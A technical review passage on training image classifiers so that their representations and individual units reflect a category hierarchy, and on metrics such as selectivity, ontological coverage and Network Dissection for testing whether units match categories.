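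### Fixed frames and one axis per category

In the idealised network that Massion and colleagues studied, ordinary training ends with all classes equally far apart. Liang and Davis (2023), in *Inducing Neural Collapse to a Fixed Hierarchy-Aware Frame for Reducing Mistake Severity*, replace that arrangement with one based on the tree. They fix the output layer's weight vectors before training, with these cosines:

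cosine = (1 − *s*) × exp(−γ × LCA height / height of the tree) + *s*

The setting γ controls the spacing between levels of the tree, and *s* is the lowest value, in steps of 0.02, for which vectors with these cosines exist. On the toy tree with γ = 2, *s* is −0.60. The cosine is then −0.01 for siblings and −0.38 for classes in different families, so the classes are much further apart than in Barz and Denzler's arrangement.

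Negative cosines require negative activations, which most convolutional networks set to zero. Liang and Davis therefore insert a small block of layers that lets negative values through. They also add a loss that compares the image's cosine with each class vector to the cosine between that vector and the vector of the image's own class. Much of the benefit came from this loss. On CIFAR-100, the frame without it gave a mistake severity of 2.37, slightly worse than the ordinary network's 2.34, and adding it gave 2.21.

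*Hier-COS* (Sani and Anand, 2025) gives every category its own axis, including the superclasses. The toy tree needs seven axes, and the paper's CIFAR-100 tree needs 134. A cheetah picture should have large values on the felid and cheetah axes and zero on the rest. Each leaf class's subspace is spanned by its own axis and those of its ancestors, so siblings share every axis except their own. The network predicts the class whose subspace contains the most of the image's feature vector.

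The main loss turns the sizes of the coordinates into probabilities with softmax and compares them with a target spread along the path to the true class. For a cheetah, the target is 0.38 on felid and 0.62 on cheetah. The extra weight on the leaf is needed to maintain accuracy, since equal weights lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy from 77.8% to 70.2%, and putting more weight on the superclasses lowered it to 51.1%. A second loss penalises activity on axes outside the path.

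Sani and Anand reran the earlier methods alongside their own, with five runs each. Each cell gives accuracy, then mistake severity:

| Method | CIFAR-100 | iNaturalist | tieredImageNet-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| cross-entropy | 77.77%, 2.33 | 70.86%, 2.23 | 73.63%, 6.95 |
| hierarchy-aware features | 77.51%, 2.24 | 70.96%, 2.15 | 73.49%, 6.92 |
| fixed frame | 77.53%, 2.24 | 71.13%, 2.05 | 73.70%, 6.90 |
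| one axis per category | 77.79%, 2.21 | 71.15%, 2.06 | 72.22%, 6.70 |

On the first two datasets, Hier-COS made slightly milder mistakes at about the same accuracy. On tieredImageNet-H, an uneven tree over 608 ImageNet classes, it lost 1.4 points. Sani and Anand suspect that their loss function doesn't allow for leaves at different depths. They also report that Hier-COS gained 2.4 points on iNaturalist with a frozen vision transformer. But they trained a five-layer module for Hier-COS and only an output layer for the baseline, so the extra layers may explain the gain.

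They prove that the predicted superclasses always agree with the predicted leaf if the features are ideal, with no activity outside the true path. Real features don't meet this condition. On CIFAR-100, the network predicted the correct leaf for 77.79% of images but was correct at every level for only 77.37%, so it named the right leaf and a wrong superclass for about 40 of the 10,000 test images.

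### A multimodal model

The newest work applies these ideas to models that take in images and answer in text. He, Tan and Peng (2026), in *Learning Taxonomic Trees with Hierarchical Representation Regularization for Large Multimodal Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which is a transformer and has no output unit for each class. Its internal features therefore have to be matched to the tree in another way:

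1. For each level of the true path, such as animal, felid and cheetah, average the vectors that represent the category's name.
2. Use that average to weight the vectors for the parts of the image, so that the parts most relevant to the name count most. The weighted sum is the image's feature vector for that level.
3. Map these vectors into hyperbolic space and penalise any child that lies outside its parent's cone, a region that opens away from the centre.
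4. Penalise siblings whose directions are too similar.

Cones are wider near the centre, so general categories tend to be placed there. With a curvature of 1, a cone's half-angle is 30 degrees at a radius of 0.4 and 11.5 degrees at a radius of 1. The sibling loss does not depend on the vectors' lengths, so it can separate the cheetah from the jaguar without moving either to a different depth.

He and colleagues measured how often the model named the correct category at every level. They trained on one example per class for the animals in iNaturalist, which are classified at six levels. Accuracy on the training classes rose from 14.1% with ordinary fine-tuning to 18.1% with the regulariser. But the original model had scored 15.9%, so about half the gain only recovered accuracy lost in fine-tuning. On classes absent from training, accuracy rose from 15.7% to 17.6%. On a set of 200 bird species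 with four levels and more training images, accuracy rose far more, from 9.4% to 35.4%.

The cone loss accounted for nearly all the improvement on the animals, and adding the sibling loss raised the score only from 17.9% to 18.1%. The choice of layer mattered more. Regularising the last of the 28 layers gave 18.1%, compared with 11.3% for layer 21 and 12.1% for every layer together. Both penalties depend only on lengths and angles, so they don't constrain what any one unit stands for.

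### Why distances and angles do not identify units

Take a layer with two units, where felids produce (1, 0) and vehicles produce (0, 1). Each unit matches one category. Now rotate the space by 45 degrees:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | After rotation: unit 1 | After rotation: unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| felid | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| vehicle | 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 |

The points are still 1.41 apart and at right angles, but unit 2 now responds equally to both categories. For any number of units, a rotation *R* leaves every dot product unchanged, (*R*a) · (*R*b) = a · b, and therefore preserves lengths, distances and angles. A loss that depends only on these has the same value before and after the rotation. Cross-entropy can also stay the same, because the output weights can rotate with the features. So neither loss favours the layer with nameable units.

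Requiring non-negative activations rules out the −0.71 but doesn't solve the problem with the cophenetic correlation, because distances stay the same if every point moves by the same amount. Adding 0.71 to unit 1 gives (1.41, 0.71) for felids and (0, 0.71) for vehicles. Nothing is negative, the distance is still 1.41, and unit 2 still has the same activation for both.

It does help when the loss fixes angles. The shift above changes the cosine from 0 to 0.45, so a loss that requires right angles would rule it out. Two non-negative vectors at right angles have no active units in common, because every product in their dot product must be zero. Barz and Denzler's targets are non-negative, and classes that meet only at the root have a cosine of 0, so in their arrangement of the toy tree, units 1 to 3 respond only to cats, and units 4 and 5 only to vehicles.

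This guarantee weakens further down the tree. For targets of length 1, the similarity between two classes equals the sum, over all units, of the products of their responses. In a tree of height 13, this similarity is only 0.08 for classes that meet one step below the root, so their responses can overlap very little. It can reach 0.92 for siblings, so units can easily respond to mixtures of classes. Even in the toy arrangement, unit 2 responds to the jaguar and slightly to the leopard but not to the cheetah, and no category in the tree groups the first two without the third. Listing the cats in a different order would give the units different meanings.

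The nameable units from the first section, one for each leaf class and one for each family, can produce the same angles if every class has a value of 0.71 on both of its units. Any two siblings then have a cosine of 0.5 and any cat and vehicle a cosine of 0, exactly as Barz and Denzler require. In general, the square of a category's value equals the increase in similarity from its parent's level to its own. The only drawback is that this takes seven units instead of five. Their loss would work just as well with these targets, so the designer can choose between nameable and unnameable units.

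Liang and Davis do the opposite, though they were not aiming for interpretability. Their construction includes a random rotation, so each unit of the last hidden layer ends up with an arbitrary mixture of classes.

| Method | What fixes the meaning of a unit |
|---|---|
| fixed class vectors | the order of the classes; no sharing between top-level branches |
| cophenetic correlation, Euclidean or hyperbolic | nothing |
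| hierarchy-aware features | nothing |
| fixed frame | a random rotation |
| one axis per category | the category assigned to the axis |
| cones in a multimodal model | nothing |

Only Hier-COS ties each unit to a category by design. Its losses depend on the individual coordinates, so rotating the feature space changes them. For example, if a felid picture has features (1, 0), the penalty on activity outside its path in the tree is 0. Rotating the features by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71), raises the penalty to 1.

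Its coordinates, however, are close to being scores, one for each category in the tree. The losses don't assign categories to the convolutional units in earlier layers, where a person would look to see what the network detected before reaching its answer. Sani and Anand report that on CIFAR-100, the average cosine between an image's features and their projection onto the correct axes was 0.97 with the second loss and 0.87 without it. With that loss, about 94% of a typical feature vector's squared length therefore lay on the correct axes. They don't report how selective each coordinate is, and the average could hide a jaguar axis that responds to many leopards.

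## Tying individual filters to categories

Rotating a layer's activation space can change what every unit responds to without changing any distance or angle between activations. To make individual units interpretable, one can choose the rotation deliberately or train each filter to respond to an assigned class. Both approaches work on convolutional layers, but most of these methods assign filters to leaf classes or to a flat list of concepts and don't use the category hierarchy.

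### Choosing the rotation

*Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) replaces one normalisation layer of a trained network with a module that whitens the layer's output and then rotates it. Whitening shifts and mixes the channels so that each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and no two are correlated. Any rotation preserves these properties, so the module can use the rotation to align its axes with named concepts. The researchers supply example pictures of each concept, and the program looks for the rotation that gives each set the highest average activation on its own axis. It updates the rotation every 20 batches and trains the rest of the network in between.

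They tested this on the 365 scene classes of Places, with objects such as "airplane" and "bed" as concepts. After one more pass over the training images, the accuracy of four networks was between 0.6 points lower and 0.2 points higher than before. In most comparisons, an axis separated pictures of its concept from other pictures better than the best single filter in an ordinary network did.

One of Chen and colleagues' controls is close to a concept bottleneck model, which trains units to predict labelled concepts and computes the class from those predictions. In this control, they trained the first few units of an ordinary layer to predict the concepts, without whitening. They divided the average cosine similarity between pictures of different concepts by the average between pictures of the same concept. The ratio was 0.94 in the ordinary network, 0.85 with the labelled units and 0.35 with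 whitening. Some of whitening's advantage is expected because it removes correlations by construction.

The name of an axis can still mislead. When the module replaced the second layer, the pictures that most activated the "airplane" axis showed white or grey objects on a blue background. The axis was responding to sky, much as the rail detector responded to rails.

Whitening suits unrelated concepts better than concepts arranged in a tree. In the two-unit layer where felids produce (1, 0) and vehicles produce (0, 1), subtracting the average over equal numbers of each gives (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), so one unit always rises as the other falls. Whitened axes must be uncorrelated, so a single axis has to represent the whole distinction, with felids at one end and vehicles at the other.

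Whitening also rules out having perfect units for both a superclass and one of its members, because the two would be correlated. If each class in the toy tree supplies a fifth of the pictures, a perfect felid unit and a perfect cheetah unit have a correlation of 0.41. Whitening would allow a felid unit alongside one that is positive for cheetahs and negative for the other two cats, which is much like a difference map. Chen and colleagues suggest relaxing the requirement so that filters may correlate within a general topic but not across topics. A superclass could be such a topic.

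### One part of one class

Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, train each filter in the top layers to detect one part of one class, such as the head of a cat, without using labels for parts. A loss on each filter compares its feature map with a set of templates, one for each position the part could occupy and a negative template for images in which the part is absent.

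A positive template is highest at its own position and falls with distance until it levels off:

template value = τ × max(1 − β × distance / *n*, −1)

Here *n* is the width of the map, β is 4 and τ is a small constant. The negative template is −τ everywhere. For a map with a single row of eight positions, the template for position 3, leaving out τ, is (0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5, −1, −1).

The fit between a map and a template is the sum of their products at each position. A map with one peak of 4 at position 3 has a fit of 4 with this template. If the filter also fires equally strongly at position 8, the fit drops to 0, and no other positive template gives a higher fit. An empty map has a fit of 0 with every template. For the negative template, 0 is the best possible fit, because any activity lowers it.

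The loss is minus the mutual information between the maps and the templates. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another, so it is high here if the map leaves little doubt about which template applies. Zhang and colleagues show that the loss splits into a constant and two entropies, which measure uncertainty:

loss = constant + uncertainty about whether the part is present + uncertainty about where it is

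Lowering the first uncertainty pushes the filter to fire for only one class, and lowering the second pushes it to fire in only one place, instead of on both the head and a leg.

The program uses class labels when it computes the gradients, not in the mutual information itself. It assigns each filter to the class whose pictures activate it most. It then trains the filter's map to fit the template at the map's highest point for pictures of that class, and the negative template for all other pictures. A mask, which remains after training, also suppresses activity far from the map's highest point before the next layer receives it.

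To test the filters, the researchers took the strongest 0.5% of each filter's activations and checked whether the active region overlapped a labelled body part. Part interpretability is the share of pictures in which a filter matches the part it matches most often. The table gives results for six kinds of animal, with the ordinary network's score first in each cell.

| Task and network | Part interpretability | Accuracy (%) |
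|---|---|---|
| one animal against other images, VGG-16 | 0.495 → 0.770 | 98.66 → 95.39 |
| one animal against other images, VGG-M | 0.357 → 0.708 | 96.82 → 94.17 |
| one animal against other images, VGG-S | 0.257 → 0.390 | 97.74 → 95.47 |
| six animals, VGG-16 | 0.723 → 0.897 | 89.71 → 91.60 |
| six animals, VGG-M | 0.502 → 0.734 | 81.93 → 88.03 |
| six animals, VGG-S | 0.435 → 0.601 | 78.15 → 86.13 |

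Interpretability rose in every row, but accuracy rose in some and fell in others. VGG-16's error rate for recognising a single animal increased from 1.34% to 4.61%. The accuracy gains with six animals are large, but the interpretable networks had an additional convolutional layer. Two years later, in *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) added an ordinary layer to the standard networks to compare more fairly where the filters fired. They did not report the accuracy of those networks, so the extra layer may explain some of the gain.

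The later paper also separates the effect of the mask from that of the loss. One measure was how much the distance between the point where a filter responds most strongly and landmarks such as the head varied across images, as a fraction of the image diagonal. In VGG-16, measured after the mask, this variation fell from 0.125 with an ordinary extra layer to 0.094 with the mask alone. Adding the loss brought no further improvement (0.096).

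Measurements of class selectivity give direct evidence that training can make single filters more selective. In VGG-16 trained on the six animals with softmax, the highest value in a filter's map averaged 67.0 for its own class and 6.0 for the others with the mask alone. Adding the loss changed these averages to 106.7 and 5.1, raising the ratio from 11 to 21. In VGG-M, the ratio rose only from 4.3 to 5.6. Because the figure for the other classes is an average over five animals, a cow filter could still often respond to sheep. The class selectivity index in the next section builds on the same two averages.

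Zhang and colleagues assume that different classes share no parts, because a dog's eyes and a cat's eyes look different in context. That assumption rules out filters for superclasses. If a filter detected the face shape of all three cats in the toy tree, training would assign it to whichever cat activated it most and then suppress it on pictures of the other two.

Spotted cats are another problem because the coat is much of what distinguishes a cheetah from a jaguar, and the loss penalises patterns that repeat across the body. The researchers concede that their method is unsuitable for textures. They also acknowledge that a long list of classes leaves few filters for each. With 512 filters and the 1,000 ImageNet classes, there would be about half a filter per class.

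### Groups of filters

Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, drop the requirement that a filter fire in one compact spot. They divide a layer's filters into groups, and each group learns to detect the same part or region, which can have any shape. The similarity of two filters is the correlation between their maps across the training pictures, plus 1 so that it is never negative. The loss rewards each group for having a large share of its total similarity inside the group:

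loss = −Σ (similarity within the group / similarity to all filters)

The program alternates between training the network and regrouping the filters by spectral clustering, which divides items into groups with strong links within each group and weak links between groups. When there are several classes, another loss makes pictures of the same class activate similar groups. A group can therefore serve more than one class, but the category tree does not affect which classes share it.

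The loss in accuracy was mostly small. On the six animals, VGG-16 fell from 89.71% to 87.51% and DenseNet-161 from 93.48% to 92.66%, while DenseNet-121 rose from 91.28% to 91.75%. In recognising a single animal, VGG-16 reached 97.12%, compared with 98.66% for the ordinary network and 95.39% for the part-template method.

Shen and colleagues measured consistency by how a filter's active regions were spread over labelled concepts, one of which was the background. A filter that always fires on the sky therefore counts as consistent, although its activation is little evidence of whether the picture shows a bird. Filters from ordinary networks also scored about as low as randomly shuffled feature maps. This is hard to reconcile with the many nameable units that Bau and colleagues found in such networks, so the average over all filters may obscure the consistent ones.

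### Class-specific gates

Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, assign filters to whole classes instead of to parts. They use a gate matrix, a table with one row per class and one column per filter in the last convolutional layer. Each entry is between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the filter's output passes through when the picture belongs to that class. Training adjusts the entries along with the network's weights.

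Pictures can take two paths through the network. The standard path ignores the gates, and the gated path applies the row for the picture's true class. The full loss is:

total loss = standard cross-entropy + λ₁ × gated cross-entropy + λ₂ × (excess of the gate total over a limit *g*)

The last term keeps the matrix sparse by penalising the sum of all its entries once it exceeds *g*. Most gates are closed, so the gated path sends back a much weaker gradient than the standard path. The researchers therefore alternate between the paths:

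1. In a gated pass over the training images, multiply each filter's map by its entry in the row for the true class.
2. Compute the cross-entropy of the resulting prediction and add the sparsity penalty.
3. Adjust the gates to lower this loss. Then divide each column by its largest entry, so that every filter is fully open to at least one class, and clip the entries to the range from 0 to 1.
4. Adjust the network's weights to lower the same loss.
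5. In a standard pass, ignore the gates and train the weights with ordinary cross-entropy.
6. After training, discard the gates and use only the standard path.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, one pass in three used the gates.

Training on the gated path leads the output layer to link a cheetah filter to the "cheetah" class. If the filter then activates on a jaguar and raises the cheetah score, the loss on the standard path penalises that activation. The gated path can't do this itself, because the filter's gate is closed for jaguars, and multiplying the filter's output by zero also blocks the gradient.

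This pressure weakens once the correct class scores well above the others. A cheetah filter can then keep responding to jaguars, as it can in a network with one map per class.

Liang and colleagues measured the result with a mutual information score. For each filter, they computed the mutual information between its activation and each class label, took the highest value, and averaged these maximums over all filters.

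| Dataset and network | Accuracy, gated training (%) | Accuracy, standard training (%) | Score, gated | Score, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 91.92 | 91.69 | 0.1603 | 0.1119 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 67.84 | 69.76 | 0.6259 | 0.5514 |
| PASCAL VOC, six animals, ResNet-152 | 85.18 | 84.47 | – | – |

Accuracy on ImageNet fell by 1.92 points, or 960 more errors on the 50,000 validation images, which contradicts the researchers' conclusion that the method makes filters class-specific without sacrificing accuracy. The method classified 23 more images correctly on CIFAR-10 and about 12 more on PASCAL VOC, where the two networks also differed in how many layers the researchers froze during training.

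The sparsity of the gates may explain the loss. On ImageNet, each filter's column in the gate matrix added up to about 1.6, so the total for all 512 filters was about 820, spread over 1,000 classes. The average class therefore had the equivalent of less than one fully open filter. On CIFAR-10, 64 filters served ten classes, and each filter was open to only one class.

A filter's score for a class can't exceed the information in the class label, which is 0.325 for one class in ten, as in CIFAR-10. Gated training raised the average filter's score from about a third of that maximum to about half. For one class in a thousand, as in ImageNet, the maximum is roughly 0.01, far below either published ImageNet score. Those scores must have been sampled or calculated differently, so they can't be compared with the CIFAR-10 scores.

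The removal test gives more intuitive evidence. When Liang and colleagues deleted the filters whose gate for "plane" was above 0.5 from the network trained on CIFAR-10, it could no longer recognise planes. A standard network still recognised planes after they deleted the 10% of its filters that responded most to planes. Gated training had evidently concentrated the information about planes in a few filters, while standard training had spread it more widely.

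This shows that the plane filters are necessary, which is a weaker result than unit alignment. A filter that fired for both planes and ships could be just as necessary. In misclassified pictures, the researchers found that the features of ships resembled the gates for planes, and the features of cars resembled the gates for trucks. They attribute these errors to features the classes share.

### Rows for superclasses

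The sparsity term discourages sharing filters between classes. On the toy tree, a filter open to all three cats adds 3 to the total of the gate matrix, while one open only to cheetahs adds 1. A filter for a superclass of 100 leaf classes would add 100. If the limit on this total equals the number of filters, as it did on CIFAR-10, any sharing exceeds it.

Giving superclasses their own rows would remove this cost. With seven filters, the matrix could look like this:

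| Row | F1 | F2 | F3 | F4 | F5 | F6 | F7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cheetah | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| jaguar | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| leopard | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| bus | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| train | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| felid | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| vehicle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each picture would use the rows for its leaf class and all of that class's ancestors, taking the largest entry in each column. A picture of a cheetah would then open F1 and F6, and a picture of a bus would open F4 and F7. All the entries add up to 7, one per filter. Without the last two rows, the same arrangement would need a total of 10, because F6 would have to be open in three rows and F7 in two. The rest of the algorithm could stay the same.

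Liang and colleagues tested only rows for leaf classes, so their results don't show whether this would work. It could fail because an open gate allows a filter to fire but does not require it to. F6 could detect the cheetah's tear mark, ignore the other two cats, and still satisfy every gate. A superclass unit therefore needs a loss that makes it respond to all the superclass's members.

### Prototypes at every branching point

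A prototype is a learned list of numbers that represents a small region of a picture. The network compares it with the features at every position to produce a map of similarities, and the highest similarity becomes the prototype's score. A prototype therefore works much like a filter with its own feature map, with the advantage that a person can look at the image region it represents.

*Interpretable Image Recognition with Hierarchical Prototypes* (Hase, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives every branching point in the tree its own prototypes, eight for each child category. On the toy tree, the root would have eight for felids and eight for vehicles, and the felid node would have eight for each kind of cat. The network classifies a cheetah first as a felid and then as a cheetah, with separate evidence for each step. At regular intervals during training, the program replaces each prototype with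 the closest region from a training picture of its own category.

Because the scores depend only on distances, the category belongs to the prototype and not to the channels underneath.

The researchers trained the network on 15 ImageNet classes. One vehicle prototype matched wheels on both pickups and sports cars, as a superclass unit should. Over five runs, the network's accuracy averaged 82.61%, compared with 82.19% for an ordinary VGG-16. But every prototype network started from the best VGG-16, which had reached 84.93%, so it is fairer to say that accuracy fell by 2.32 points.

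About 76% of the test regions closest to a prototype came from the right category, or 79% when training also included pictures of random noise. As an example of the mismatches, one ambulance prototype seemed to detect lettering and also responded to a wine bottle and an assault rifle. Hase and colleagues note that this may do no harm, because the network uses the ambulance prototypes only to choose among vehicles. But someone interpreting the units one at a time would be wrong to label this one "ambulance".

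This method allows a superclass prototype to detect only one member of the superclass. Manogaran, Maruf and colleagues (2024), in *What Do You See in Common?*, call such prototypes over-specific. If one prototype under the cat family detects a lion's mane and another detects a bobcat's spots, together they cover both species, but neither represents a trait the two species share. The researchers wanted to find traits that related species inherited from a common ancestor, so these prototypes were useless to them.

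An earlier method penalised a prototype only if it fired for nothing in a batch. Manogaran and colleagues apply the same penalty separately to each species:

over-specificity penalty = −Σ ln tanh(total score on the species' pictures in the batch)

The sum runs over all the species that the prototype is supposed to cover. The function tanh is 0 at 0 and approaches 1 for large values, so the penalty grows steeply for any species on which the prototype hardly responds. Suppose a batch has one picture of each cat:

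| Felid prototype | cheetah | jaguar | leopard | Penalty on the whole batch | Penalty per species |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tear mark | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 6.33 |
| face shape | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 1.23 |

The earlier penalty has little effect on the tear mark, while the new one strongly encourages a response to the jaguar and the leopard. Unlike the superclass loss in min-pooling, it does not require the cheetah's own prototypes to respond to the other two cats.

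A discriminative loss covers the other half of unit alignment by penalising a prototype for responding to species on other branches. For each of these species, it adds the prototype's highest score in the batch, so a felid prototype that fires on a bus increases the loss. Together, the two losses come closer to training a unit to represent a superclass than the gate matrix or the part templates do.

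The members of a superclass sometimes share no visible feature, especially near the root of a tree based on descent. The method therefore multiplies each prototype's highest scores across the species it should cover. The product is 0.51 for the face shape and 0.002 for the tear mark. A separate module learns to flag prototypes with low products, without affecting their training or the classification. A person can then disregard the flagged prototypes, even if a superclass has none left.

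Manogaran and colleagues applied the method to 190 species of birds, as well as to fishes, butterflies, spiders and turtles. They report that its prototypes were more accurate and consistent than those of earlier methods and transferred better to species absent from training. They object that a 2023 extension of concept whitening to known hierarchies cannot point to specific parts of a picture.

Even these losses do not fully align units with categories. A prototype can satisfy the over-specificity loss by responding to one picture of each species in a batch and missing the rest. The discriminative loss penalises responses only to the other branches at the same node, so a cheetah prototype can respond to a bus without penalty. The same gap allowed the ambulance prototype to respond to a wine bottle.

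## Measuring whether units match categories

Most of the methods described so far were published without measurements of single units, so nobody can tell from the results whether their units match categories. Several tests could settle this question. It makes sense to start with those that need only class labels and to leave experiments with people, which cost the most, until last.

### Class selectivity at each level of the tree

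The cheapest test compares a unit's average responses to different classes. Run held-out images through the network, average the unit's feature map for each image, and then average those values over all the images of a class. The class selectivity index is:

index = (highest class average − mean of the other class averages) / (highest class average + mean of the other class averages)

The class selectivity index is 0 if a unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) adapted the index from neuroscience, where similar indices describe single brain cells.

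Suppose a unit's averages are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 for the three cats of the toy tree and 0.1 for each vehicle. The four classes other than the highest-scoring cat average 0.425, so the index is (0.9 − 0.425)/(0.9 + 0.425) = 0.36. That looks low for a unit that clearly detects felids. The superclass averages are 0.8 for felids and 0.1 for vehicles, which gives an index of 0.78. An evaluator therefore has to compute the index at every level of the tree.

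| Unit | cheetah | jaguar | leopard | bus | train | Leaf index | Superclass index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| felid detector | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| cheetah detector | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| cheetahs and buses | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The cheetah detector gets a perfect score as a felid detector, although it doesn't respond to the other two felids. Because a unit can have a high superclass index while detecting only one member, interpreting the index requires checking the unit's response to each member.

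A long list of classes can also give a high score to a unit that responds to two unrelated classes. On the toy tree, the unit for cheetahs and buses scores only 0.60 over the leaf classes. If the dataset had 100 classes and the unit ignored the other 98, its response to buses would hardly raise the mean over the 99 classes other than cheetah, and the index would be 0.98.

An index based on averages can also be high for a unit that fires mostly on pictures outside its category. Suppose a unit fires at full strength on 80% of cheetah pictures and on 1% of all other pictures. Its index is again 0.98, but with 1,000 classes of equal size, only about 7% of the pictures that make it fire show a cheetah. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs trained* (2020) compared several measures on a large set of units in AlexNet and found that the units with the highest selectivity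 missed many pictures of their class, fired on many pictures of other classes, or did both. The paper recommends reporting the hit rate (the share of a class's pictures that make the unit fire) and the false-alarm rate (the share of all other pictures that make it fire).

The index stays between 0 and 1 only if activations can't be negative, so it doesn't suit whitened axes. It also becomes less sensitive near 1. In the part-template experiment of the previous section, the added loss nearly doubled the ratio of a filter's peak response for its own class to that for the others, from 11.2 to 20.9, but an index built from those peaks would rise only from 0.84 to 0.91. Batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales activations during training, lowered the index in the networks that Morcos and colleagues tested, while the mutual information between units and classes rose. A regularised network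 and its baseline should therefore use the same normalisation.

In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) measured a mean selectivity index of 0.35 in an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and 0.22 in a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. Both figures are for leaf classes, and some of the low-scoring units might have scored higher on categories one level up the hierarchy.

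### Hypernym height and ontological coverage

The same class averages can show which category a unit fits best. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced two measures for this. Start with the set of classes to which the unit responds, and find their lowest common hypernym, which is simply the LCA of the whole set. Hypernym height is the average number of steps from the classes up to that category. Ontological coverage is the share of the category's leaf classes that are in the set:

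coverage = classes to which the unit responds / all leaf classes under their lowest common hypernym

A unit that responds to all three cats has height 1 and coverage 3/3 = 1. One that responds only to the cheetah and the jaguar has height 1 and coverage 2/3. A unit for a single class always has coverage 1, so height and coverage need to be reported together.

A single stray class can sharply lower a unit's coverage. A unit that responds to all five classes in one of CIFAR-100's groups has a coverage of 1. If it also responds to one class from another group, the smallest category that contains all six is the root, which has 100 leaf classes, so coverage falls to 0.06. A unit that responded to six classes chosen at random from different groups would get the same score. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can penalise a largely coherent unit too heavily.

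An F1 score avoids the collapse. For any category, it is twice the number of correct responses, divided by the sum of that doubled number, the misses and the false alarms. The unit with the stray class has five correct responses, one false alarm and no misses, so its F1 for the group is 10/11 = 0.91. The evaluator would compute F1 for every category in the tree and keep the highest score.

Coverage and F1 both depend on the cutoff above which a unit counts as responding. For the felid detector in the table above, a cutoff of 0.5 gives full coverage of felids, while a cutoff of 0.75 excludes the leopard. A cutoff of 0.05 includes the vehicles, which makes the unit a perfect detector of "object".

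Olson and colleagues applied their measures to DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned from images without labels. They did not score its units directly. For each of its 40 layers, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large stock. Its loss has two parts:

loss = reconstruction error + λ × sum of the feature activations

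The second part keeps most features at zero for any one image, which tends to make each feature more specific. Each autoencoder had 12,288 features and took as input DINOv2's summary vector for the whole image.

In the early layers, the summary vector held almost no information about the image. At layer 24, most features responded either to a single class or to many unrelated ones. One exception responded to seven species of bird, with a coverage of 0.119, because ImageNet has 59 bird classes. By layer 36, 90 features that responded to more than one class had full coverage. They included features for whales, warships, woodwind instruments, and sharks and rays. (A sentence in the paper's discussion credits the early layers with the stronger match to the hierarchy, but the results show the opposite.)

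The 90 matching features are under 1% of the total, and some of the categories they match are tiny. The whale category, for example, contains only grey whales and orcas. Still, chance does not explain the number. A thousand classes can form at most 500 non-overlapping two-class categories, out of 499,500 possible pairs. If every feature responded to two random classes, at most about 12 of the 12,288 would match a complete category, and larger categories are much harder to match by chance. So a network trained without labels or a category tree can contain features for whole superclasses, at least after an autoencoder has separated them.

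### Overlap with labelled regions

Class averages show which pictures excite a unit, but not what in the picture excites it. If trains always stand on rails, a train detector and a rail detector have the same averages. Network Dissection tells them apart with photographs in which people have outlined and named the contents. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled such a collection, called Broden, with labels for objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. The procedure has four steps:

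1. Record the unit's feature map on every image and find the threshold that only 0.5% of all map positions exceed.
2. Enlarge each map to the size of its image and mark the area above the threshold.
3. For each concept, add up over all images the area where the marked and labelled regions overlap, and divide it by the total area that either of them covers. The result is called the intersection over union (IoU).
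4. If the highest IoU is above 0.04, count the unit as a detector and name it after that concept.

Suppose the images contain 100,000 pixels, of which 2,000 show felids. The unit marks 500 pixels, and 400 of those show felids. The IoU is 400/(500 + 2,000 − 400) = 0.19, which is well above the threshold.

The threshold is lenient. With these numbers, a unit needs only 97 pixels on felids to pass, so it could be labelled "felid" with 81% of its strongest activity somewhere else. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. That supports comparisons between networks more than it supports the label of any particular unit.

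Broad categories, such as the superclasses in a taxonomy, also have lower maximum scores, because every unit marks 0.5% of the area however large its category is. A perfect felid unit could score at most 500/2,000 = 0.25 here. If a category such as "animal" covered more than 12.5% of the image area, no unit could reach 0.04. The published method counts only images with some label of the same kind, which shifts these limits somewhat. To test for superclasses, an evaluator should combine the outlines of all their members and either adjust the marked area to the size of the category or compare each score with its maximum.

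Raters accepted 71% of the automatic names for the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer that people could interpret, compared with 91% of the names that other people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic names and 82% of the human ones. Broden has few labels for the simple patterns that early layers detect, and a unit that detects something Broden doesn't label gets a low score even if it does so consistently.

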